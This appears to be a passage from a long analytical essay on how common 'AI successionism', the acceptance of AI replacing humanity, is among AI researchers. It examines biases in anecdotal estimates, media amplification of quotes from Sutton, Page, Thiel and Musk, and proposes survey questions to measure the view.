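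A claim that "up to 40% of AI safety researchers are fine with human extinction" would combine the number from the third row with the belief from the first. It would quadruple Critch's highest figure and apply it to a community in which many people chose their jobs to keep humanity alive. A company could just as easily make the opposite mistake by answering a question about handover with the true statement that hardly any of its staff want humans to die out. The public still wouldn't know how many of them want an AI in charge.

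Even an exact figure for handover support couldn't be used to work out how many researchers are successionists, because nobody has asked the supporters whether they would also accept human extinction. Suppose 35% of a lab's researchers supported handover, and all the lab's successionists were among them. Successionists would make up about 2% of the researchers if one in 20 supporters would accept extinction, and about 9% if one in four would. Both results fall inside Critch's range.

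## In which direction are the reports likely to be wrong?

Critch's range of 1% to 10% comes from his own conversations. Reports like his depend on who chose to raise the subject and how much they were willing to admit. Some of the resulting errors make the view seem more common than it is, and others make it seem less common.

### How a rare view can seem common

In the simplest kind of report, an insider says they have met people who would be fine with AI replacing us. Suppose 2% of AI insiders are successionists, and someone has 200 acquaintances in the field, each drawn independently. The chance that they know at least one successionist is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and on average they would know four. Even if only one insider in 200 were a successionist, the chance of knowing at least one would be 63%. As long as successionists speak openly, almost any well-connected insider could truthfully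 say "I have met such people", even if the view is rare in the field.

Real acquaintances come in clusters, such as a team at one lab or the regulars at one party, so they aren't independent. If successionists cluster too, many insiders will know none, while those with a story to tell journalists may know a dozen.

Successionists probably also bring the subject up more often than others, since people who take it for granted that humans should go on existing have little reason to say so. Suppose 3% of insiders are successionists, and in a given year 40% of them get into a conversation about whether AI should replace us, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 insiders, that is 12 of the 30 successionists and 97 of the other 970. Someone who estimated the share of successionists among insiders from an accurate count of those 109 people would put it at about 11%, nearly four times the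 true figure.

I made up the fourfold difference in how often they talk about it, but the real difference may well be larger around people known for worrying about extinction.

Successionists may share their views with Critch, who cares about the question and will argue back, but never mention them to the colleague who keeps the computers running. Most people who write about successionism are like Critch, so this selective sharing raises the estimates that reach the public.

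People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups. YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans to guess what percentage of adults belonged to each of 43 groups. The average guess was 21% for transgender people, when the true figure was about 0.6%, and 30% for gays and lesbians, when it was 3%. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to uncertainty. In this account, people who don't know a group's size shift their guess towards what they would expect of groups in general. An insider who guesses that 5% of colleagues are successionists may be overestimating for the same reason.

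Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that uncertainty is only part of the explanation, because rare things also attract attention and are easier to remember. In experiments they cite, participants saw a set of Black and White faces and then estimated the proportions. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which is hard to explain as a drift towards the typical size of a minority. When either group made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated the Black minority much more than the White one. These experiments were about faces, but a colleague who says that AI should replace humanity is surely more memorable than one who talks about chip prices.

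Several reporters may also be describing the same few people. If ten writers each say they have met three successionists, they could be talking about anywhere from three to 30 people. Critch, Sun and Teslo didn't name the people they quoted or described, so readers can't check for overlap. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a general failure to distinguish true from false consensus, and readers of these reports could easily make that mistake. Overlap wouldn't make any one writer's estimate too high, but it would make ten reports look like much stronger evidence than they are.

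Finally, people say things they don't believe. A researcher may defend human extinction because nobody else at the table can refute the argument, or just to provoke someone. Suppose 2% of insiders are successionists, and 3% of the others have at some point said something that made a listener think they were successionists. Out of 1,000 insiders, listeners would count the 20 successionists and about 29 people who aren't, so the apparent share would be about 5% instead of 2%.

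Listeners can also think a real successionist is joking. But if 20 of 1,000 insiders are successionists, that mistake can remove at most 20 people from the count, while taking jokes seriously could wrongly add up to 980. For a view this rare, misunderstandings are much more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it.

A broad definition of successionism also inflates estimates. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch lists attitudes that he thinks can lead to successionism. One is shortsightedness, which he compares to that of oil executives who do nothing about global warming. A developer fixated on the next product launch might behave recklessly without ever having considered whether human extinction would be acceptable. If Critch counted some such people in his guess, his range is too high for successionism as defined here.

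### Why successionists may keep quiet

The main reason to think the reports are too low is that the view is taboo. Someone who tells a colleague that human extinction would be fine risks losing a friend, and someone who tells a journalist risks a headline that names their employer. If 6% of insiders are successionists and half of them hide it, a listener with a perfectly representative set of acquaintances would hear the view from 3% of them, and couldn't tell this field from one where only 3% hold the view and none hide it.

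Differences in talkativeness don't help a listener tell these two fields apart. Suppose the open half are four times as likely as other people to discuss the subject, while those who hide their view are as likely to discuss it as everyone else. Recognisable successionists would again make up about 11% of the people discussing it. A listener who took 11% as the true share would be overestimating in both cases, but the true share could be 3% or 6%.

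People in this field adjust what they say about AI to suit the listener. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described talking to people who would probably be put off by a high probability of transformative AI arriving soon, and later noticing that they had unintentionally given these people lower numbers than usual. The commenter had also felt a little uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers. A belief that humanity needn't survive is much more embarrassing to reveal than a forecast.

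Successionists presumably hide their views more from employers and journalists, whom they have most reason to fear, than from each other. Concealment also probably makes recent reports understate how common these views are by more than older reports do. When Critch wrote his post in October 2024, few people outside the field had heard of successionism. By November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly rejecting even a handover, so an employee who wanted AI to replace humanity had a better reason to keep quiet.

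### Guessing what colleagues think

Even someone who had heard from a fair sample of colleagues could misjudge the field, because people use their own opinions as a guide to everyone else's. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign reading "Eat at Joe's", and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do it. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of others would too, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would agree.

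Some gap is reasonable, since your own choice is a little evidence about what people like you would choose. But the effect can go far beyond that. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how differently people understand the same words, participants tended to think that about two-thirds of others would share their answer, even when almost nobody else did.

A successionist who says that lots of people at the lab agree is therefore a poor source for how many do. Opponents such as Critch, Lanier, Bengio, Sun and Teslo dislike the view, so the same effect will lead them to guess too low if they use their own reaction as a guide. It probably affects Critch less than it would an engineer who finds the idea absurd and has never discussed it, because Critch has heard many colleagues disagree with him.

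Pluralistic ignorance is a different error, in which people misjudge what their group privately thinks because they rely on what its members say and do in public. In the clearest case, most members privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it.

Some of the best evidence that AI researchers misjudge each other's views comes from a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) asked them whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and what percentage of their colleagues they thought would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, and the published results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

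Respondents made their biggest error in predicting how many would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Their average prediction was 47%, but only 17% agreed. The statement is a strong version of a well-known argument by Richard Sutton, whose views on machine succession disturbed Bengio. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most of the community thought.

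By contrast, respondents underestimated how critical their peers were of the field's quality. Sixty-seven percent agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had predicted. This looks like pluralistic ignorance. Michael and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that critics of the field may be less likely to speak up in public.

Colleagues may overestimate how common successionism is because, like the claim about scaling, it has prominent supporters and makes for lively debate. They may also miss some of the people who hold it, since it is awkward to admit to, as are the doubts about the field's quality.

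Respondents who said they were completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. So an insider who sounds sure about what everyone at the labs believes shouldn't be trusted more for sounding sure.

The survey's design would make predictions of support for a view as rare as successionism close to useless. Respondents made their predictions in bands of 20 percentage points, and the analysis treated each answer as the middle of its band. If a view had 2% support and every respondent correctly picked the lowest band, the average prediction would be 10%. This effect is far too small to explain the 30-point error about scaling.

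### Counting people through their acquaintances

Critch made his estimate by thinking about the people he knew. A formal counterpart is the network scale-up method, which began after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City. Researchers wanted to know how many people had died, and one of them asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. Public-health researchers now use the method to estimate the size of groups whose members often hide, such as people who inject drugs. *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (2025) is a recent example from Jordan.

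The idea is that if 5% of the people you know belong to a group, then perhaps 5% of the population does. One person's acquaintances are a small and peculiar sample, so researchers add up the answers of many respondents:

estimated share = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Here *y*₁ is the number of group members that respondent 1 knows, *d*₁ is the total number of people that respondent 1 knows, and so on for all *n* respondents. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives the example of a sample with 100,000 connections, 5,000 of them to people who inject drugs. The estimate is that 5% of the population injects drugs, and multiplying this share by the size of the population gives the estimated number of people in the group.

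Hardly anyone can say how many people they know, so researchers estimate it from groups of known size. Suppose there are 100,000 AI developers, and a respondent knows six of the 2,000 who spoke at certain conferences last year. Six is 0.3% of the speakers, so the respondent probably knows about 0.3% of all developers, or 300 people.

The method gets a lot of information from a few interviews. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. It is √(*p*/*N*), where *p* is the estimated share and *N* is the total number of acquaintances. If 50 developers each knew 200 others, and 3% of those acquaintances were successionists, the standard error would be √(0.03/10,000), or less than 0.2 percentage points. With a single developer who knew 300 others, it would be a full percentage point.

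Those figures allow only for chance. They are correct if everyone is equally likely to know members of the group, and if respondents know which of their acquaintances belong to it and can remember them all, but usually none of these conditions is met.

People tend to know others like themselves, so doctors know many other doctors, wherever they live. Laga and colleagues mention a study that produced an unusually high estimate of how many people had HIV because its respondents all lived in Florida. A representative sample reduces this problem, since respondents who know unusually many members of the group being counted balance those who know unusually few. AI researchers' networks are uneven too. Michael's team advertised their survey on Twitter and through personal contacts, among other routes, and 58% of their respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the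 field's main professional association. In China, the figures were 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

Respondents also don't know everything about their acquaintances. For *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014) interviewed 163 men who injected drugs and 76 women who sold sex in two Iranian cities. They asked the interviewees how many people they knew with each of 20 common first names, and how many of those people knew about their drug use or sex work. On average, 54% of the men's acquaintances knew about the drug use and 45% of the women's knew about the sex work. Among the men's acquaintances, 88% of those who also injected drugs knew, compared with 40% of the others.

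If successionists behave similarly, Faggella would hear about a much larger share of them than Critch would, because they would expect Faggella to sympathise. But nobody has measured what share of a successionist's acquaintances know their views, and other groups are a poor guide because the share varies widely. Maghsoudi and colleagues cite 77% for heavy drug users in Brazil and 24% for men who have sex with men in Ukraine. Dividing an apparent 3% by those figures gives about 4% and 12.5%. *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013) found that statisticians can adjust for uneven mixing without outside information, but not for what respondents don't know about their acquaintances.

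The men in Iran also knew only about 69% as many people as the general population did, so fewer respondents could have counted them. With successionists, this error may go in the other direction. If Lanier is right that the few believers are in very influential positions, many people know them. If three times as many people knew the average successionist as knew the average developer, successionists would come up three times as often in other people's answers, and the estimate would be three times the true number.

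Feehan and Salganik also point out that respondents may count people outside the group, which makes the estimate too high. They say that earlier work on the method doesn't seem to have considered this. It may be a minor problem in a study of drug injection, but it is a serious one for an opinion that people can express as a joke.

These errors can be large. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* describes research in Curitiba, Brazil, where the scale-up method's estimate of the number of heavy drug users was ten times as high as another standard method's.

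### What Critch's circle can support

Critch's guess resembles a scale-up study with one respondent who didn't report his counts. Suppose he counted 5% of the developers he knows as successionists. To estimate the share in the whole field, we would multiply that 5% by the fraction of those people who meant what they said. We would then divide by the fraction of successionists he knows who let him find out their views, and by how common successionists are in his circle compared with the field. The values in this table are invented.

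| People he counted who meant it | Successionists he knows who let him find out | Successionists in his circle, compared with the field | True share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Equally common | 5% |
| Half | All | Equally common | 2.5% |
| Half | All | Twice as common | 1.25% |
| All | Half | Equally common | 10% |
| All | Half | Half as common | 20% |
| Half | Half | Equally common | 5% |

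All of these values are plausible, so the same 5% could reflect a true share anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Talking to more people in the same circle wouldn't narrow this range much, because they would probably be unrepresentative in the same way.

What his contacts told him does make a very small share hard to believe. In the earlier example, ten of 300 developers told him that humanity should end. Even if successionists were four times as common among his contacts as in the field, and nobody hid the view, the share in the field would be about 0.8%. The share could be as low as one in a thousand only if successionists were even more overrepresented among his contacts, or if many of the ten didn't mean what they said.

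The top of his range is much less certain and could be too low or too high. Critch can't have counted successionists who never told him, so his experience doesn't rule out a share above 10%. But his contacts probably include more successionists than a random set of developers would. He has spent over a decade among people who think about what advanced AI will do to humanity, and they are more likely than most developers to have reached an unusual conclusion about it. He wasn't simply describing the effective altruism community, though, as he wrote that he hadn't engaged much with it for about six years.

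Critch's guess would be too low only if enough successionists hid their views from him to outweigh the biases in the other direction. Suppose successionists are twice as common in his circle as in the field, and 80% of the people he counted meant what they said. His guess would then be too high unless more than 60% of the successionists he knows had hidden their views from him. That much secrecy is possible, since in Iran 60% of the non-injecting acquaintances of men who injected drugs didn't know about the drug use. But drug use can lead to prison, which gives people more reason to hide it, and many of Critch's colleagues told him their opinion to his face. His guess is therefore more likely to be too high for the field as a whole than too low.

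## Why do a few striking quotes come to stand for a whole field?

Elon Musk's bootloader post has surely reached far more people than Critch's estimate. Most people who have heard of successionism probably know it from quotes like Musk's. Richard Sutton, Larry Page, Peter Thiel and Musk keep turning up in the coverage. Of the four, only Sutton and Page clearly approved of machines replacing people, and Page's words come from other people's memories.

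### The quotes in context

Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award in March 2025. When David Price interviewed him for the *Wall Street Journal* that year, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. According to the extracts on Slashdot, Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. "If it was really true" that we were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK."

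That is successionism as defined here, but it is conditional. Sutton told Price only that he could imagine a time when humans were no longer the most interesting part of the universe, not that they are holding it back now. He had sounded less hypothetical in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), where he said "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans." Like the researcher on the New York balcony, he seems to think the important part of us would survive in the machines.

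Page's line about digital life being the "natural and desirable next step" comes from Max Tegmark's memory of an argument between Page and Musk. Landymore places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015, while a summary on Slashdot dates it to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Readers who see both dates could easily think Page made the case twice. Page doesn't speak to a reporter in any of these accounts, and his views may have changed in the more than ten years since the argument.

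Thiel, a billionaire technology investor, is on the list because he hesitated in an interview. In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat brought up people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, then that there were "so many questions implicit in this." When Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes." *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange.

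Thiel went on to say he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. When uploading minds to computers came up, he said "I'd rather have my body." Even Torres, a harsh critic of Thiel's transhumanism, doesn't think he favors replacing us with AIs. Thiel may have hesitated because he was unsure whether the redesigned, immortal people he hopes for would still count as the human race. But the pause is more memorable than the answer, and a clip that ends before the "Yes" will mislead viewers.

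Musk's post is the hardest to interpret. In late September 2026, President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On October 4, Musk announced that he preferred "SI" too and would rename one of his companies to match, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. When another user remarked that Musk had been "calling it SI in 2014", Musk replied that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

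The user was presumably thinking of Musk's August 2014 post, which Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without "hope" or "unfortunately". By October 2026 he was describing a way for the bootloader to succeed.

Torres collected several reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines." The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species, though Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk sued in 2024. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence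 Could Mean Success* (2026) presented the post as a new version of an old warning from a man who still worried about AI safety.

*The Silicon Man*, which is about the 2025 post, notes that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. The bootloader just stops running because its work is done. So even if Musk meant the metaphor exactly, people might still be around in his successful future, with nothing important left to do.

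Musk clearly approved of superintelligence spreading to the stars, but it is much less clear whether he would accept human extinction. He founded SpaceX to settle people on Mars and Neuralink to help them merge with machines, and in September he endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the frontier labs to slow down. Someone would need to ask him whether he would still consider the spread of superintelligence a success if no people were left.

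### About a dozen names

The same people appear in article after article. By a rough count, five pieces from 2024 to 2026 name about a dozen people as examples of successionism or of the ideas behind it. The pieces are Jacobin's article, Price's essay, Jan Kulveit's essay on how successionist ideas spread, Sigal Samuel's Vox article, and Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026). Six people account for most of the examples. Page, Sutton, Daniel Faggella and the investor Marc Andreessen each appear in at least three of the pieces, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appear in at least two.

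Several people on the list don't belong in a count of successionists. Thiel said yes to human survival, and Torres doesn't think Sam Altman is an AI successionist. In the manifesto passage Kulveit quotes, Andreessen wrote that people are "masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is nearly the opposite of wanting machines to take over. Kulveit included it as an example of celebrating power, which successionists could borrow, and didn't claim that Andreessen is one of them. But a reader skimming a page of quotes under the heading of AI successionism could easily miss that.

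The list is short partly because few believers will speak on the record. Samuel had promised not to name the researcher who was okay with extinction, so other journalists can't look him up as they can Faggella, who is happy to talk. Reporters also prefer to quote famous people over unknown engineers. So the list would probably look much the same whether there were 50 successionists in AI or 5,000.

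### From "niche" to "secretly hoping"

Price's essay is an example of what can happen when one publication retells another's story. The table lists four descriptions of the same people in order of strength. Landymore was writing about Price's essay directly, so his headline wasn't based on Slashdot's.

| Where the words appear | Attitude | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Price's essay | "Untroubled by the possibility that AIs might eventually push humanity aside" | "A niche position", with "influential believers" |
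| Slashdot's headline | "Unconcerned If AI Defeats Humanity" | No indication, though the extracts below it include "niche" |
| Landymore's opening | "Actually pretty okay with" humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out | "Some" of the people leading the AI industry |
| Landymore's headline | "Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind" | "Top AI Industry Figures" |

Being untroubled by a possibility doesn't necessarily mean hoping for it. Most people are untroubled by the thought that the sun will burn out, but hardly any hope it will. The headline also changed being pushed aside to being wiped out. "Secretly" is wrong for Sutton and Faggella, whom Landymore went on to quote, because they had given their opinions to a national newspaper.

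Landymore dropped the word "niche" but kept Jaron Lanier's remark that the number of believers is small and the "if" in Sutton's answer. He also pointed out that Sutton doesn't make the decisions at big tech firms or design their models. The article is considerably more careful than its headline. Readers could have worked out that the headline was exaggerated if they finished the article, but not if they only saw the headline in a feed.

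Landymore's version made a subtler change to Lanier's testimony about the talk at researchers' dinners and parties. It has Lanier saying that "many AI researchers complain" that people are too committed to the human species, which turns a claim about what researchers discuss into one about what many of them think.

### Why a warning doesn't cancel a story

Readers may notice words like "niche" and "small" but still give them little weight. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group neither. The story changed readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general, even among those told that she was atypical.

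Lanier's word "small" is a similar warning. If readers respond to it as Hamill's did, they may remember that the belief is unusual and still think worse of AI researchers as a group because of Sutton.

Hamill and colleagues studied people's opinions of a group, not their estimates of how many members fit the example. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) reports an experiment on such estimates. People read a news report about farms in financial trouble. One version described only failing farms, while another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers of the first version gave the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, although they also had general information that should have corrected them. The results were much the same when the researchers asked a week or two later.

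An article about successionism that quotes only successionists resembles the version with only failing farms. If 2% of AI researchers were successionists, an article with the true proportions would have to quote 49 researchers who think human extinction would be bad for every successionist like Sutton. Almost no editor would print that, because the 49 quotes would be very dull to read.

But Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) cite other studies in which, under certain conditions, general statistics influenced people more than individual examples did. That is reassuring for news stories on unemployment or crime, where reporters can look up the statistics. But no one has measured what share of AI insiders hold successionist views, so a careful reporter can only offer a word like "niche", which readers can take to mean anything from one person in a thousand to one in ten.

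The speakers' fame may also matter. According to *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* (2012), ordinary people whom journalists seem to have picked at random influence viewers more than other speakers in the news do, partly because viewers trust them and see them as similar to themselves. Sutton and Musk are famous, so readers may generalize from them less. The unnamed researcher on the balcony could be more persuasive as a sign of what the labs are like, because he could be any researcher there.

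The experiments were not about AI, and the size of the effect on readers' beliefs about successionism is unknown. *Exemplification Effects* (2020), a meta-analysis of many such studies, noted that most publications had reported some effect. But it was still unclear which types of examples work, and whether they change people's own opinions as well as their impressions of how things are. It is safest to expect the quotes to raise readers' estimates by an unknown amount.

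### Is the view spreading?

Samuel wrote in her Vox article that successionism "has been gaining ground among technologists over the past decade." Vox later called it a "growing movement" in promoting a podcast episode about her article. Torres had gone further in July 2025, writing that the idea of replacing our species with autonomous AIs had become "wildly popular within Silicon Valley" over the same period.

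Samuel's evidence is a series of episodes, from Page's quarrel with Musk in 2015 through the rise of e/acc to Faggella's New York symposium. This is decent evidence that people with successionist views have become easier to find and better organised, since they now have a name for their position and events to attend. But it doesn't show that a larger share of AI researchers hold these views, because people who already held them in 2015 could have started attending events once there were some.

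A writer's starting point also affects whether these views look old or new. Wright starts with Moravec, who was already writing in 1987 that humans could take pride in machines that would call themselves our descendants, and the headline is that the end of humanity has "Always Been Part of the Plan". In a *Guardian* article quoted in Patheos' *The Next Stage of Evolution?*, Eduardo Porter instead describes "a new belief set" that is uniting some of the world's wealthiest men. Neither writer had figures from the 1980s to compare with today's.

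Torres's main source is Lanier, who told Vox that he met people in AI who believed "it would be good to wipe out people". Torres reports that Lanier meets many of them. A few months later, Lanier told Price that the number of believers was small. Both could be true if Lanier meets an enormous number of people, but neither is about change over time.

Kulveit offers a theory of why the view should spread in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous for humanity, and they are speeding it up anyway. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Ideas that relieve the discomfort will tend to catch on whether or not they are true. Many such ideas are available, including that AIs are our children, that preferring humans is a form of bigotry, and that nobody can stop progress. Together,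 they let someone who is building our replacement feel like a hero. Kulveit expects this pressure to be strongest among people socially closest to the development of human-level AI, and to increase as it approaches.

This is a plausible prediction of how an engineer might become a successionist, but no measurements support it. Kulveit calls successionism a "less common" result of the pressure. An engineer can also decide that it's better if the good guys build AI first, that safety work has to happen close to the action, or that the risk isn't that high. Lab researchers gave Jasmine Sun similar reasons. Others can relieve the discomfort by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did. If most people respond in one of these ways, the pressure could keep rising for years without producing many successionists.

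One commenter objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about AI safety. Worrying about AI can also make people feel heroic and on the right side of history. If the same mechanism can explain the spread of both successionism and its opposite, it can't show which is growing.

Coverage has grown. Price's and Kulveit's essays both appeared in October 2025. Samuel's article, the podcast episode about it, and Wright's piece followed in 2026. By October, Torres was complaining that the term "AI successionism" had been "making the rounds". Some of this was coverage of other coverage, which can grow without any new successionists. Once a view has a name, writers can also search for examples of it and apply the name to things people said years ago. All of these pieces could have appeared even if the share of successionists had not changed since 2015.

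The number of successionists can also rise while their share falls. Anthropic grew from about 300 employees to about 3,000. If 2% of the original staff were successionists and the share then fell to 1%, their number would still have grown from six to 30. Anyone who went to parties with Anthropic staff would meet more successionists than before, and would probably conclude that the view was spreading through the company even though it had become half as common.

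Showing that successionist belief has grown would require asking comparable groups of AI insiders the same question at least twice, and no one has done that. The closest substitute is a series of posts by Elon Musk, who described humans as a "bootloader" for AI in 2014, 2025 and 2026 and sounded more cheerful about it each time. These posts are some evidence of a trend, but only in Musk's own views.

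### When one person's view is enough

These quotes are poor evidence about thousands of researchers but much better evidence about the people who said them. If the head of an AI company told an interviewer that he would be happy for humans to die out, that would be alarming even without a survey. His answer would hardly change the percentage for the whole field, but that percentage wouldn't reflect how much power he had, just as it doesn't for Anthropic's seven co-founders.

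Influential people also affect policy without building anything. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun worries that safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people can't even agree that humans should stay in control. A few speakers with large audiences could cause that problem even if almost every engineer disagreed with them.

For this purpose, though, the exact words of the powerful people matter, and the four quotes are weaker evidence than they look. Sutton gave the clearest statement, but he doesn't run an AI company. Page had enormous power over Google, but we know his views from other people's accounts of an argument in 2015. Thiel has money and political connections, but he said the human race should survive. Musk runs a company that builds frontier AI, so his opinion matters most, but his post is the most ambiguous of the four quotes.

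## How could the share be measured?

An interviewer could find out whether Musk would accept human extinction by asking a good follow-up question. Finding out what thousands of less famous researchers and engineers think would take a survey, and nobody has run one. Several people have polled other groups on similar questions, and their polls are useful for designing such a survey.

### Similar questions, other people

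One of the oldest examples is in *The Artilect War*, a paper by Hugo de Garis from about 2008. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect vastly more capable than ours. At the end of his talks on the subject, he usually asked the audience to vote on whether we should build such "godlike" machines even though they might one day choose to wipe us out. The result was usually between 60/40 in favour and 60/40 against.

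Half of those audiences voted yes, but that only meant accepting a risk of extinction, whereas a successionist would accept extinction itself. People who agree to heart surgery accept a risk of dying, and hardly any of them would be fine with dying. The question also didn't specify the size of the risk, so one person might have voted yes with a 1% risk in mind and another with 50%. De Garis noticed that most people, like him, were highly ambivalent, which a yes-or-no vote can't record. He gives no audience sizes and doesn't say who the voters were, except that they had chosen to come to his talk and had just listened to it.

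The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reached far more people with an online survey that accompanied the book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. They said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist and who should be in control if it arrived, and they chose among 12 futures from the book. One of these, "Benevolent Dictator", is a form of handover in which an AI openly runs society and most people think that's a good thing (Conn, 2017, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*). The book also has a scenario called "Descendants", in which AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit.

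A vote for "Descendants" would be a fairly clear sign of successionism. The absence of one is much harder to interpret, because a person can find that future acceptable and still prefer another of the 12. The survey was also open to anyone who came across it, so its 15,000 respondents, though interested in superintelligence, are not a sample of people who build AI.

*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had the opposite problem. The forum's readers include many AI safety researchers, but very few of them voted. The post asked whether humanity's losing power to AI would count as "doom", and about 80% of 21 respondents said it wouldn't. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of forum readers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%. Those who said no may also have meant only that they reserve the word "doom" for extinction. The post also included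 a discussion question much closer to successionism, about how much value there would be if a rogue AI settled the universe instead of humans or digital copies of human minds.

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported the newest poll, which is about handover. The firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The remaining 41% may not all support such a world, because some people in polls like this are unsure. When asked about a world without work, for example, 65% were against it, 20% welcomed it and 15% didn't know.

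The futures in the poll were meant to be hopeful ones in which people survive, so the poll can't show how many Americans would accept human extinction. Its respondents were also drawn from the general public, and a random sample of 2,000 American adults would probably include at most one or two people who research or build AI for a living.

Psychologists have asked the public about extinction without bringing in AI. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 6.5% of one American sample, 6.8% of another and 9.1% of a Chinese sample said it would be good if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Another 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. Those who said it would be good aren't necessarily successionists, because they might have been thinking of the climate or farm animals, and they weren't told that anything would come after us.

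But their answers show why a survey of insiders should put the same questions to a comparison group, such as chemists who publish at a similar rate. If 7% of AI developers said that human extinction would be fine, Critch would seem to have been right, but AI developers might also be much like everyone else. If 6% of the chemists said the same, working in AI would have little to do with it.

### Four questions

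The most obvious survey question, whether people agree that "AI should replace humanity", could give misleading answers. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes three problems with questions like this, using a poll that asked young Americans whether they agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". People who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree with any statement. The phrase "is a myth" is ambiguous. And on such a sensitive subject, some people take offence, or answer to express a feeling instead of their actual opinion. "AI should replace humanity" has all of these problems. It doesn't specify whether anyone dies, and an annoyed researcher might well choose "agree" as a joke.

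It would be better to describe particular futures and offer a choice of reactions. Here is one way to do it.

1. In each of these futures, the AIs are conscious and about as happy as people are today. What would you think of each one?
   - A: People freely choose to have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left. AIs carry on without them.
   - B: AIs take over against the wishes of most people, and no humans survive.
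   - C: Humans survive and govern themselves, but AIs outnumber them a thousand to one.

   *Answers for each: It would be good / It would be acceptable / I don't mind either way / It would be bad / I don't know*

2. Suppose people could confirm that an AI was trustworthy, and that humans would survive and live well under it. Should they permanently put it in charge of where society goes?

   *Answers: Yes, I'd want that / Only if the alternatives were worse / I don't mind either way / No / I don't know*

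3. Whatever anyone does, do you expect AI eventually to replace humans or take control of society?

   *Answers: Yes, it will replace humans / Yes, it will take control, but humans will survive / No / I don't know*

4. In a sentence or two, why did you answer as you did about future A?

Future A is meant to separate the absence of humans from the killing of humans. Without it, someone who answers "bad" might only be objecting to the killing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that such details affect people's answers. They asked 2,507 lay people in Britain and the United States about catastrophes that kill everyone and catastrophes that leave some survivors. More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, or when the extinction involved less direct harm.

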